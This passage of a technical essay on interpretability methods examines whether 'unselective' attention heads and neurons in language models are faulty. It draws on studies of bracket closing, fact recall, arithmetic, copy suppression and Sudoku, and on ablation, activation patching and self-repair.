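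They are also not seven independent cases. Meta made CodeLlama-7b by training Llama2-7b further, so each head in CodeLlama-7b started as the head with the same number in Llama2-7b. Of the 20 heads in Llama2-7b that pass on anything, at least 12 also pass on something in CodeLlama-7b. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be less than one head. The neuron L19N11 also passes on one and four brackets in both models. Shared ancestry would be expected to produce this overlap, so it adds little evidence that models in general develop these components.

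Comparing the two models can still show what further training changes. L30H0 passes on two and three brackets in Llama2-7b and on all four bracket counts in CodeLlama-7b, so training on code seems to have extended an ability the head already partly had. L31H8 passes only on two brackets in Llama2-7b and only on four in CodeLlama-7b, which looks more like a constant preference for one token that shifted to another.

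Pythia would allow a proper replication because its developers have released the models that Trott used, along with copies saved during training. The released starting points only go up to 410 million parameters, far below the 6.9 billion in the bracket study's Pythia model, but even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million, closes one and two brackets perfectly. The saved copies would also provide partly trained baselines. If heads pass on two sub-tasks before the model can close brackets, then passing isn't a sign of a working mechanism.

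### Contexts that would separate the explanations

More prompts from the same four templates would add very little. New contexts help most when they break the links between nesting depth and the other things that rise with it in those templates. Each prompt below breaks one of them:

| What the component might be using | Prompt ending | Brackets needed | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of `str` calls | `print(int(abs(454` | 3 | There are no `str` calls |
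| The number of opening brackets | `print(str(1),str(454` | 2 | There are three opening brackets, one already closed |
| The length of the line | `print(convert_number_to_text(454` | 2 | The line is long but shallow |

It would be hard to explain how a head stays accurate in all of these contexts unless it has some way of tracking open brackets. Miller and colleagues' earlier prompts covered some of these contexts.

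Testing a head on other kinds of bracket would check a different sort of generality. If the head also distinguishes `]]` from `]]]` in nested lists, it probably uses a general measure of nesting. If it succeeds only with round brackets, it might be relying on something specific to function calls. Failure on square brackets would narrow the claim about the head, but it wouldn't make the mechanism for round brackets unsound.

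Longer and messier contexts matter because a poor method can give the right answer on every short, clean prompt. For example, the averaging that Gao and colleagues found in their small model could separate the depths on lines as short as those in the bracket templates. A component that relied on this averaging could pass all four sub-tasks but fail on long lists or after comments with stray brackets.

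Real code would include such cases without anyone having to think of them. A tester could take positions in existing Python files where the next token is one of the four bracket tokens and score each head there. Single closing brackets are presumably far more common than runs of four, so the tester should still calculate accuracy separately for each answer. Otherwise a head that always favours `)` would have high overall accuracy.

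## Whether an unselective component is a faulty one

Rai and colleagues conclude from the bracket study that models predict by combining many unselective components, and err when the noise from the faulty ones outweighs the output of the reliable ones.

These two conclusions are in some tension. All seven models get one and two brackets right on at least 99% of prompts, and they do so with the same unselective components, so a lack of selectivity can't by itself explain the failures. It must also matter which wrong tokens the components promote. If they promote different ones, their mistakes can cancel out, and their sum can be selective even though no single component is.

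### How mistakes cancel

Two components, A and B, can each fail the first criterion and still produce the right answer together. Suppose A scores the correct token x and two distractors, y and z, at 2, 3 and 0, while B scores them at 2, 0 and 3. Each component has a margin of −1, but the totals are 4, 3 and 3, so the model predicts x. Without A, it would predict z, and without B, it would predict y.

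By the second criterion, both components and their sum promote distractors in this example. With the threshold at half of the highest score, A promotes x and y, and B promotes x and z. The sum has a highest score of 4, so the threshold is 2 and all three tokens pass. A model can thus be right every time and still have poor precision by this measure. Rai and colleagues report precision only for single components, and a figure for the whole model would have been a useful comparison.

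Margins don't simply add up, but their sum does set a lower limit on the model's margin. Leaving normalisation aside and counting the starting vector as one more component:

model's margin ≥ sum of the components' margins

In the example, the components' margins add up to −2, while the model's margin is 1. If every component passes on a prompt, the model must rank the correct token at least as high as every distractor, but many components can fail whether or not the model ranks it that high. A component that passes doesn't directly narrow the correct token's lead over any distractor. One that fails narrows at least one lead, but it may widen another that matters more.

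How much noise a model can tolerate depends on how widely the mistakes are spread. Suppose each component adds *s* to the correct token and a larger amount, *s* + *g*, to one wrong token. If the components' favourite mistakes are spread evenly over *k* wrong tokens, the correct token wins when

*g* < (*k* − 1)*s*

The bracket task has three distractors. If the components favour them evenly, each component could add almost three times as much to a wrong token as to the right one, and the model would still answer correctly. But if every component favours the same wrong token, *k* is 1 and the model always fails, however many components contribute.

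GPT-2 XL's failures look like the second case. It scores 0% on three- and four-bracket prompts, so its components' mistakes there must add up in the same direction. This supports Rai and colleagues' account of the errors, but it doesn't show that the components responsible are defective in general. They might be harmless, or even necessary, on the one- and two-bracket prompts that the model gets right.

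### Facts as the overlap of two broad sets

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found sums of this kind in Pythia-2.8b, a smaller relative of the Pythia model in the bracket study. They used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". By their definition, a model computes an answer additively if:

1. several components each raise the correct token's logit relative to the vocabulary's average;
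2. those components raise meaningfully different sets of tokens;
3. their contributions reinforce each other on the correct token, even if no single component ranks it first.

They illustrate this with a model that classifies numbers by whether they are divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" for every even number, another adds 1 to "true" for every multiple of 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". For 12, "true" gets 2, which is more than 1.5, so the output is "true". For 9, "true" gets only 1, so the output is "false".

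Treating the multiples of 6 and the other numbers as two sub-tasks, and counting ties as failures, the first criterion would give:

| Part | Multiples of 6 | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 100% | 0% |
| Multiples of 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Constant | 0% | 100% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% |

No part passes on both sub-tasks, so the 70% rule would label all three faulty, although the model is never wrong.

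For the real model, Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a person's sport or a landmark's country. They split each head's contribution to the correct token's logit by the part of the prompt it came from. They called a head a subject head if the subject ("The Colosseum") supplied on average more than ten times as much as the relation ("is in the country of"), and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed.

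Subject heads promote attributes of the subject regardless of the question. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, such as countries, mostly regardless of the subject. The feed-forward layers, taken together, also promote countries in general, without promoting the correct one more than the others.

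In the earlier example, x is Italy, y is another country and z is Rome. A relation head raises Italy and the other country, and a subject head raises Italy and Rome, so only Italy gets support from both. Traces of both kinds of noise remain in the output. For the Colosseum, the model ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

Across all prompts, subject heads supply 18% of the final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. So more than half comes from relation heads and feed-forward layers, which mostly don't distinguish the right answer from others of its kind. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. Removing any one group's direct contribution increased the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) on all eight relations reported.

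This is good evidence that unselective components can be useful. Relation heads and feed-forward layers lift countries above the rest of the vocabulary. When the distractors are other countries, that lift largely cancels, and the choice of Italy depends on the subject heads and mixed heads. A test with countries as distractors would correctly show that relation heads don't make this choice, but it wouldn't show that they do harm.

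Some heads in the study also promote only a narrow set of answers without adding much noise in practice. Head 17 in layer 22 promotes basketball and no other sport, so it would pass only when basketball is correct. But it attends less to athletes who play other sports, which should weaken its output on those prompts. Component accuracy doesn't measure the strength of an output, so it would count those weak outputs as full failures.

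The pattern may not hold as strongly in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favours the correct sport, raising basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Earlier heads had apparently copied information about the athlete to the words this head reads, because the preference disappeared when the researchers blocked that copying. They also kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten, so the study explains how the summed contributions produce the correct answer better than it explains how they fail to.

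### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines much larger sums, such as "226 − 68 =", in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. These models represent each number in the test as a single token, so the answer is one token among many, as with the brackets.

The researchers first swapped component outputs between prompts to find which components affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads move the operands and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

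The researchers then compared the pairs of operands that activate each important neuron with the numbers that its output vector promotes. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the tokens for those numbers. Other neurons respond to an operand's range or to whether it is even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, which they call a heuristic. They defined the types of rule after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that the model's own categories may differ.

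Several rules together can give the answer even when no single rule does. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented rules, that one neuron adds 1 point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 point to every number from 140 to 165, and a third adds 1 point to every number ending in 8. The answer, 158, gets 3 points, and no other number gets more than 2.

The range neuron would fail the first criterion for almost every number in its range, because a neuron can rank at most two different answers first. It would also do poorly on the second, because it promotes dozens of wrong answers along with the right one. The neuron is useful because its coefficient is large when the result is in the range and small otherwise, but both criteria ignore the coefficient's size.

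Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the cause of errors, using 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, whereas they should have had fewer if the model failed because it lacked suitable rules. However, the total that these neurons added to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts.

This suggests a third explanation for errors, besides missing or overshadowed mechanisms. The right components may be present but promote the correct answer too weakly. The evidence is weak because the difference was small and the comparison covered only 100 prompts. The comparison also measured support only for the correct answer. A wrong answer might have gained even more support on the failed prompts, which would fit the overshadowing explanation.

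In arithmetic, though, neurons are hard to divide into reliable and noisy ones. The same neuron raises the logits of both 158 and 168, whether the correct answer is 158 or 168, so its useful contribution and its noise come from the same output vector.

### Components that lower tokens

The useful components discussed so far all promote the correct token. Others help by suppressing wrong tokens, and the scoring rules suit these components even less.

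GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the correct name in sentences about Mary and John, as Wang and colleagues found. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain why. They studied one of these, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), on ordinary web text:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to that token.
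3. It lowers the token's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Overall, L10H7 reduces the model's loss.

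In the sentences about Mary and John, the correct name is already in the text and the earlier components usually predict it. L10H7 therefore lowers that name's logit and would fail the first criterion. The same head would pass with "war" as the correct token and "love" as the only distractor. It behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in results comes from the choice of prompts.

A component that lowers whichever answer the model already favours does the opposite of the amplifiers that Agarwal and colleagues found. If there are two candidates and the model is right 90% of the time, such a suppressor scores only about 10%. Under the 70% rule, the suppressor would count as faulty and the amplifier as sound, although neither responds to which answer is right.

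Lowering a correct answer can still help if the model is too confident. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99% but is right only 90% of the time, and there is one alternative. Its average loss is

−0.9 ln(0.99) − 0.1 ln(0.01) = 0.47

If a suppressor reduces the model's confidence to 90%, the average loss falls to 0.33, although the model makes just as many errors. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces overconfidence in GPT-2 Small, but they caution that this may be a side effect and not the reason the head developed.

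Copy suppression probably doesn't explain why so many heads fail in the bracket study. Those prompts contain no closing brackets, so a copy suppression head would have no earlier `))` to attend to and suppress.

This question bears on a related dispute about what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asking where it is. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, describe such cases as a competition between a mechanism that recalls the fact and one that copies from the prompt, and they trace how one comes to dominate the prediction.

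A head that makes "Paris" win might specifically lower false statements, or it might lower anything the model is about to copy. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a reproducibility study of this and other work, concludes in favour of general copy suppression, because strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts. If the prompt had placed the tower in Paris, we would expect the head to lower "Paris". A test using only false statements would make such a head look like a reliable source of facts. Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' behaviour depends on the subject area, especially in larger models, so even a mixture of true and false statements might not be enough if they all concern geography.

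### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

Sudoku is the clearest example of how lowering the scores of wrong answers can make a sum selective. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer that solves the puzzles correctly 97.5% of the time. Each of its tokens places one digit in one cell. A digit is allowed only if it doesn't already appear in the cell's row, column or 3×3 box.

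Many heads in the middle layers each attend to a particular group of rows, columns or boxes. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of the missing ones. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages, the logits of illegal placements in each head's area rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in another, comparable area fell slightly.

Suppose the column already contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, the row contains 5 and 6, and the box contains 7 and 8. The cell must be 9. If each of three heads subtracts 1 from the digits present in its area and adds 1 to the missing ones, the scores are:

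| | 1 to 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column head | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row head | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box head | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No head scores 9 above all the other digits. The column head gives it the same score as four others, and the row and box heads each give it the same score as six others. If ties were broken at random, the column, row and box heads would pick the correct digit 20%, 14% and 14% of the time, but adding their scores always gives the correct digit the highest total. The trained model follows this pattern less exactly, but in 98.8% of such cases the correct digit ranks first among the nine for its cell before the last feed-forward layer runs.

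That last layer contains 91 neurons with a different function. Each responds when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and then raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount. This makes the model fill that cell instead of another, but doesn't help it choose the digit. Replacing the relevant neuron's output with its mean lowered the correct placement's logit by an average of 11.4.

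These neurons perform at about chance and count as extremely noisy when the distractors are the other eight digits for the cell, but they pass easily when the distractors are placements in other cells. Both results are accurate because the two sets of distractors test different decisions.

### How the two criteria would label these components

Nobody has applied the two criteria to these components, but the published descriptions make the likely results fairly clear:

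| Component | Distractors | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | Other countries | About chance | Promotes many countries |
| Subject head | Other facts about the subject | Often fails | Can promote several facts |
| Number-range neuron | Other numbers | Fails for most answers | Promotes many numbers in its range |
| L10H7, with Mary and John | The other name | Usually fails | Doesn't promote the correct name |
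| Sudoku row, column or box head | Other digits for the cell | Slightly above chance | Promotes most missing digits |
| Sudoku single-candidate neuron | Other digits for the cell | About chance | Promotes all nine digits |

Most of these results would correctly describe what each component favours on its own, but they would not be evidence that the component makes the model worse.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked mechanisms "that actively suppress noise". Such mechanisms are a problem partly for their additive assumption and partly for the scoring. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss comes directly through the final logits, where it is an ordinary negative term in the sum. But the head doesn't arrive at that term additively, because its output depends on what earlier components predict. Strengthening one of those components could therefore also strengthen the suppression.

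The scoring also loses the contributions that do add up across components. Suppose a model wrongly writes `))` when it needs `)))`, and a head gives `))` a score of −3, `))))` a score of 0.1 and the other two bracket tokens 0. The head lowers the score of the wrong token by 3, which could be enough to correct the error. But its margin is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so it fails the first criterion. If it gives any unrelated token a positive score, it also fails the second.

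### What would justify calling a component faulty

If "faulty" means misleading on its own, then components A and B, the relation heads, and the Sudoku heads are all faulty, even though each can be necessary for a right answer. The label also applies to 1,017 of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, which gets 96% of the bracket prompts right. Rai and colleagues' other term, "unreliable contributor", fits these components better, because it implies only that one shouldn't rely on them individually.

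A stricter definition calls a component faulty only if removing it improves the model. A and B would not be faulty by this definition, but the result still depends on the prompts and on how improvement is measured. For example, without L10H7's direct contribution, GPT-2 Small would favour the correct name more strongly in the sentences about Mary and John, but it would predict ordinary text less well.

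For the bracket errors, it would make more sense to start with the wrong token the model writes. On each failed prompt, a researcher can calculate every component's logit difference with that token as the only distractor. The components with the most negative differences contributed most to the error, and removing them would show whether the model does better without them. Repeating the removal on prompts the model gets right would show how much accuracy the model loses on those.

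Rai and colleagues strengthen the components that do well instead of removing those that do badly, so their experiments don't directly test whether the components they call faulty cause the errors. L27H24 in CodeLlama-7b, which promotes two brackets whatever the prompt requires, is a good candidate for a direct test, though any fault may be limited to the longer answers.

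## Removing or replacing the component

If head L27H24 causes some of CodeLlama-7b's bracket errors, the model should make fewer of them without it. Testing this requires changing the head's output while the model runs, because component logits leave out how later components use, cancel or make up for that output.

### Ablation

Ablation takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the logits.
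2. Run it again, but replace the component's output with something uninformative before it enters the residual stream.
3. Let every later layer compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Compare the two sets of logits over many prompts, and repeat the test with random components from the same layers as a control.

Because the later layers recompute in step 3, the change is the component's total effect:

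total effect = direct effect + effect through later components

The readout approximates only the direct effect. The other term can be larger, and it can have the opposite sign.

The result also depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of `)))` on average and 6 when the prompt needs three brackets. Replacing its output with zero removes all 6, while replacing it with its average removes only the 1 that depends on the prompt. Using zero is more disruptive because later layers were trained on a residual stream that contains the usual 5. The model may therefore fail because that constant is missing, even though it carries no information about the brackets. A third option is to use the head's output on another prompt, which is a realistic vector but brings in information about that prompt.

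### Activation patching

The third option becomes more informative when the researcher chooses the other prompt with care. Rai and colleagues use activation patching of this kind to find circuits for the bracket sub-tasks, as a rival to their own way of choosing components. It needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt that it answers correctly.
2. In the corrupted run, it gets a similar prompt with a different answer, and the researcher saves each head's output.
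3. In the patched run, it gets the clean prompt again, but one head's output comes from the corrupted run.

The corrupted prompt replaces one `(` token with the single token `((`. For example, `print(str(454` becomes `print((str(454`, which needs three closing brackets instead of two. The number of `str` calls and the number of tokens stay the same. This removes a weakness of the four templates, in which both rise with nesting depth. A head that only detects `str` would produce much the same output on both prompts, so swapping its output would have little effect.

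They score each head by how far the swap moves probability from the correct token *r* to *r*′, the token that the corrupted prompt needs. With *P* for probabilities in the clean run and *P*′ for those in the patched run:

effect = ½ × [ (*P*′(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P*′(*r*)) / *P*′(*r*) ]

Both terms are relative changes, which gives small probabilities a lot of weight. Suppose patching one head raises *r*′ from 0.1% to 1% and lowers *r* from 95% to 90%. The effect is ½ × (9 + 0.06) = 4.5, although the model still answers correctly. If patching another head lowers *r* from 95% to 20% and leaves *r*′ at 0.1%, the effect is ½ × (0 + 3.75) = 1.9. The second head ranks lower even though it matters far more to the answer.

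### How large the bracket circuits are

To build a circuit, Rai and colleagues keep the *K* highest-scoring heads and give all the others their outputs from the corrupted run. They count a head separately at each token position, and they keep every feed-forward layer, because testing neurons as well would have cost too much computation. Faster methods that approximate patching didn't produce acceptable circuits. These are the values of *K* at which the circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.9:

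| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | none |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | none |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | none |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | none | none |
| Llama2-7b | 9 | 24 | 50 | none |
| CodeLlama-7b | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL both answer every two-bracket prompt correctly, but GPT-2 Small needs one head at one position, while GPT-2 XL needs 8,179 head-position pairs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so its circuit keeps each head at almost seven positions on average, which hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

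The single head in GPT-2 Small works alongside all of the model's feed-forward layers, which may do most of the task. The researchers reached 8,179 heads by going down the ranking, not by finding the smallest set that could do the task. If one necessary head ranks 8,000th because of how the effect score weighs probabilities, the circuit has to include thousands of heads that may be irrelevant.

A faithfulness of 0.9 is also weaker than it sounds. The measure is based on the correct token's logit as a share of the highest logit. The model gets all the selected prompts right, so its share is always 1. Provided the highest logit is positive, a circuit's share falls below 1 on a prompt only if the circuit gives another token a higher logit than the correct one. Every circuit in the table averages between 0.90 and 0.98, so each must get some prompts wrong.

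The method cannot account for the failures that the bracket study set out to explain. Patching from a clean run works by disrupting a correct answer, so it cannot identify circuits for sub-tasks on which a model always fails, such as three and four brackets in GPT-2 XL.

### Replacing components in failed runs

A researcher can study errors by patching in the other direction, from a successful run into a failed one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for a different mistake in *When Context Changes*. They tell a model the value of a variable, such as a user's preferred learning style, change it one or more times, and ask for the current value. The model often returns an old one. The problem isn't limited to small models. On logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 such questions correctly. But the component tests cover only open models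 because they need access to a model's internals.

In Qwen2.5-7B, they paired 120 failed prompts with successful ones that had the same values in the same places. The only change was that the earlier assignments referred to other variables, so they no longer competed with the current one. They then moved parts of the successful run into the failed run and measured recovery:

recovery = 100 × (gap after replacement − failed gap) / (successful gap − failed gap)

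The gap is the current value's score minus the old value's. Replacing the residual stream in late layers recovered 78% of the gap on average, while replacing it in early and middle layers recovered nothing. Replacing the keys of the old assignments (the vectors a head compares with the last position to decide where to attend) recovered 49%. Replacing the current assignment's key made the error worse, with a recovery of −21%. So the error seems to come from how strongly the old assignments attract attention.

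To identify individual heads, Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test every head in turn. They chose heads that promote old values on one set of examples and removed them on another. This corrected 38.4% of 73 old-value errors, compared with an average of 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. Most of the random sets fell between 0.8% and 29.9%, so a single random set would have been a poor control. When the researchers chose and tested the heads on the same examples, the figure was 6.4 points higher, which shows how much a test without separate data can overstate the effect.

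Removing heads chosen for promoting the current value had no comparable effect. It made 4% of 81 correct answers switch to an old value, compared with 3% when random heads were removed. A component can therefore push towards the right answer without being necessary for it. Other components may have substituted for the removed heads, or the correct answers may have had a large enough lead to survive the loss.

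### Right output, wrong position

Guo and colleagues also measured separately where two of the Pythia heads attend and what they transmit from there. The first measure below is the share of attention on the current value. The second is how much the vector that the head would transmit from that position favours the current value's token over the strongest alternative.

| Head | Measure | When the model is right | When it gives an old value |
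|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | Attention to the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| L8H10 | Preference in what it transmits | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| L8H2 | Attention to the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| L8H2 | Preference in what it transmits | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Each head transmits almost as good a signal from the current value in failed runs as in successful ones, but gives that position much less weight in the failed runs. Component accuracy would mark L8H2 as wrong on many of these prompts, just as it marks L27H24 as wrong on three brackets, without distinguishing between their faults. L27H24 appears to attend to a sensible place but write the wrong number of brackets, while L8H2 could write the right token but attends to the wrong place.

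The cause of L8H2's fault lies in earlier components, which determine the keys it compares. When Guo and colleagues replaced the inputs to those keys from twelve earlier components with inputs from a successful run, they recovered 75% of the gap in the model's final answer. Random inputs from the same layers recovered 6%. Removing L8H2 would therefore leave the cause in place. The experiment doesn't show what the twelve components compute, and the researchers don't claim that these components track which assignment came last.

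A repair at one point may also stop working later in the conversation. Restoring the current assignment's key corrected 93% of Pythia's failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between them. A replacement experiment on short prompts could easily overstate how much a single component matters in longer ones.

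### Heads that write both right and wrong answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, combine the readout with removal in one score. They studied tasks that need many similar steps, such as multiplying long numbers or following a parity puzzle through 50 actions. The errors cluster at a few kinds of token. In the 50-action puzzle, 78.6% come from recalling the wrong name. They looked for the attention heads that promote the model's chosen token at these points, whether or not it is correct.

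The usual way is to read each head's output as token scores. They preferred a different measure because the plain readout ignores the other heads in the layer and whatever the residual stream already contains. Take the stream just after a layer's heads have added their outputs, and convert it into probabilities with the unembedding matrix. Let *p* be the probability of the chosen token, and *p*′ its probability after subtracting one head's output:

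answer-writing score = (*p* − *p*′) / *p*

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logits of both `))` and `)))`. If the rest of the stream already puts nearly all the probability on those two tokens, subtracting the head changes almost nothing, so its score for `)))` is about 0. If the rest of the stream spreads the probability thinly over thousands of other tokens, subtracting the head divides the probability of `)))` by about 20. The score is then 0.95, even though the plain readout is the same as in the first case.

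Unlike the promotion rule in the bracket study, the score isn't affected by a constant that the head adds to every logit. But because the score divides by *p*, a head can score highly for a negligible change. A head that raises a token's probability from one in a million to five in a million gets 0.8. Since later layers aren't recomputed, the score still measures only the head's immediate effect, not what the full model would do without it.

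For Qwen2.5-7B on the parity puzzle, 6 of the 10 highest-scoring heads were the same for correct and incorrect predictions. The model has 784 heads, so two unrelated lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. When the model was wrong, two of the leading heads ranked both the wrong token and the right one near the top of their outputs, at average ranks of 2.5 and 4.3. These heads look more like the amplifiers in the study of sign errors than like separate sound and faulty components. They pass on competing signals, and the stronger one determines the prediction.

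To find where the competition starts, Li and colleagues set each head's output to zero at every position and let the whole model recompute. Removing certain heads in early layers ruined both correct and incorrect predictions. Among the remaining heads, almost none supported both correct predictions and errors. Removing any one of four heads that supported errors raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on the parity errors. Three of the four are in the model's first layer, where a readout over output tokens would be least likely to reveal what they do.

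The researchers then used removal to fix errors as the model wrote its answers. They trained a small model to choose among eight harmful heads, removed its top three choices one at a time, and took a majority vote on the next token. When they gave the system the positions of the errors, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. When the system estimated those positions from the model's uncertainty, accuracy reached 48.5%. Knowing where an error is gives a large advantage, since almost any change there might help. But the choice of head matters too, because even with known positions, random choices did worse than the trained model's choices on all three tasks where the researchers compared them.

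### Circuits that leave out the errors

If separate heads support right and wrong answers, a circuit built to explain the right ones may omit whatever causes the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found this problem for the sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 Small scored the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They tested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had published and circuits from three automated methods. They replaced everything outside each circuit with averages and counted how often the circuit's top name matched the model's.

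The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The published circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 by the average logit difference, yet it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there are only two candidate names, the circuit picks the correct one in the other 84.8% of cases where the whole model is wrong. This would be expected if other components outweigh the ones that promote the correct name.

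Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because errors are close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had similarly small margins. This narrowed the gap on several multiple-choice tasks, but a gap remained for every circuit they tested on the name task. The results also depend on the choice of replacement. With outputs from other prompts instead of averages, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

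To find out what the published circuit lacked, they searched for heads to put back. The best extension added 63 heads, again counting each position separately. On new prompts where the model made 225 errors, it raised the share of those errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so putting back almost any heads makes the circuit a little more like the model. Just shifting the circuit's scores towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

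The added heads mostly promote the wrong name indirectly. In the published circuit, some heads send a signal that steers later, name-copying heads away from a particular name. Some of the added heads pass these signalling heads information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". This changes where the name-copying heads attend, and they copy the wrong name. Moving only the altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Replacing the object information with that for "snack" restored the right name in 107 of them.

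In these cases, the interference affects the good heads' inputs, before the final sum. A search for components with large component logits for the wrong name would find the name-copying heads, which produce the right answer on most other prompts. The bracket study may also miss this kind of interference. Rai and colleagues selected circuit heads using only prompts that the model gets right, and they don't report whether the circuits reproduce its mistakes.

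### Self-repair

Removing a component can also understate its contribution, because later components make up for the loss. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer in a Google DeepMind language model, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. It appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and would encourage backups to develop.

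Wang and colleagues found that other heads can compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads copy the correct name more strongly once the usual name-copying heads are gone. Compensation can also happen without dedicated backup heads. A copy suppression head lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components predict. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "love", and a later suppression head subtracts half of that. Removing the first head takes away 3, but the suppression head then stops subtracting 1.5, so the logit falls by only 1.5. The final normalisation can have a similar effect, because its divisor is usually smaller once the head is removed.

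In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to the normalisation and part to small groups of neurons.

A small effect from ablation is ambiguous. If removing L30H0 from CodeLlama-7b barely changed its accuracy on brackets, the head might be unimportant, or it might contribute most to promoting the correct token in the intact model but have other components that can replace it. A researcher can distinguish these cases by removing the head twice, once letting later components respond and once fixing their outputs at the original values. If the model's answer changes only when those outputs are fixed, the later components were compensating.

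### Labelled heads with modest effects

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had labelled subject-verb heads because they tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In a sentence such as "The flower by the bed is", the next word could be "blooming", which suits the flower, or "made", which suits the bed. If these heads determine what the model treats as the subject, forcing them to attend only to "bed" should make "made" the more likely continuation.

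The researchers measured this on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour when the flower is the only noun and 0 matches its behaviour when the bed is. The intact model averaged 0.94. Forcing all four heads onto the wrong noun lowered the average to 0.72, so the model still treated the flower as the subject more often than not. Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of resampled comparisons. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so it doesn't show that the labelled heads matter more than random ones. On a measure that uses the whole vocabulary, the figure was 3.5%, just below the threshold.

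The labelled heads have a modest influence, and the evidence that it exceeds that of ordinary heads is mixed. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes. They used only 48 sentences, all with the same structure, and the heads were labelled by where they attend, not by what they write. The result is a reason for caution about attention patterns like the one Rai and colleagues cite in support of L30H0, but the study didn't directly test heads that score well on component logits.

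### Testing a whole claimed mechanism

Ablation asks whether a component matters. Causal scrubbing asks whether a complete account of the computation is right. It works as follows:

1. State what information each part of the model carries, and which parts are irrelevant.
2. Pick an input. For each relevant part, find a different input that matches the first on the stated information and may differ in everything else.
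3. Run each relevant part on its own substitute input, and run the irrelevant parts on random inputs.
4. Combine the results and see how well the model still performs.

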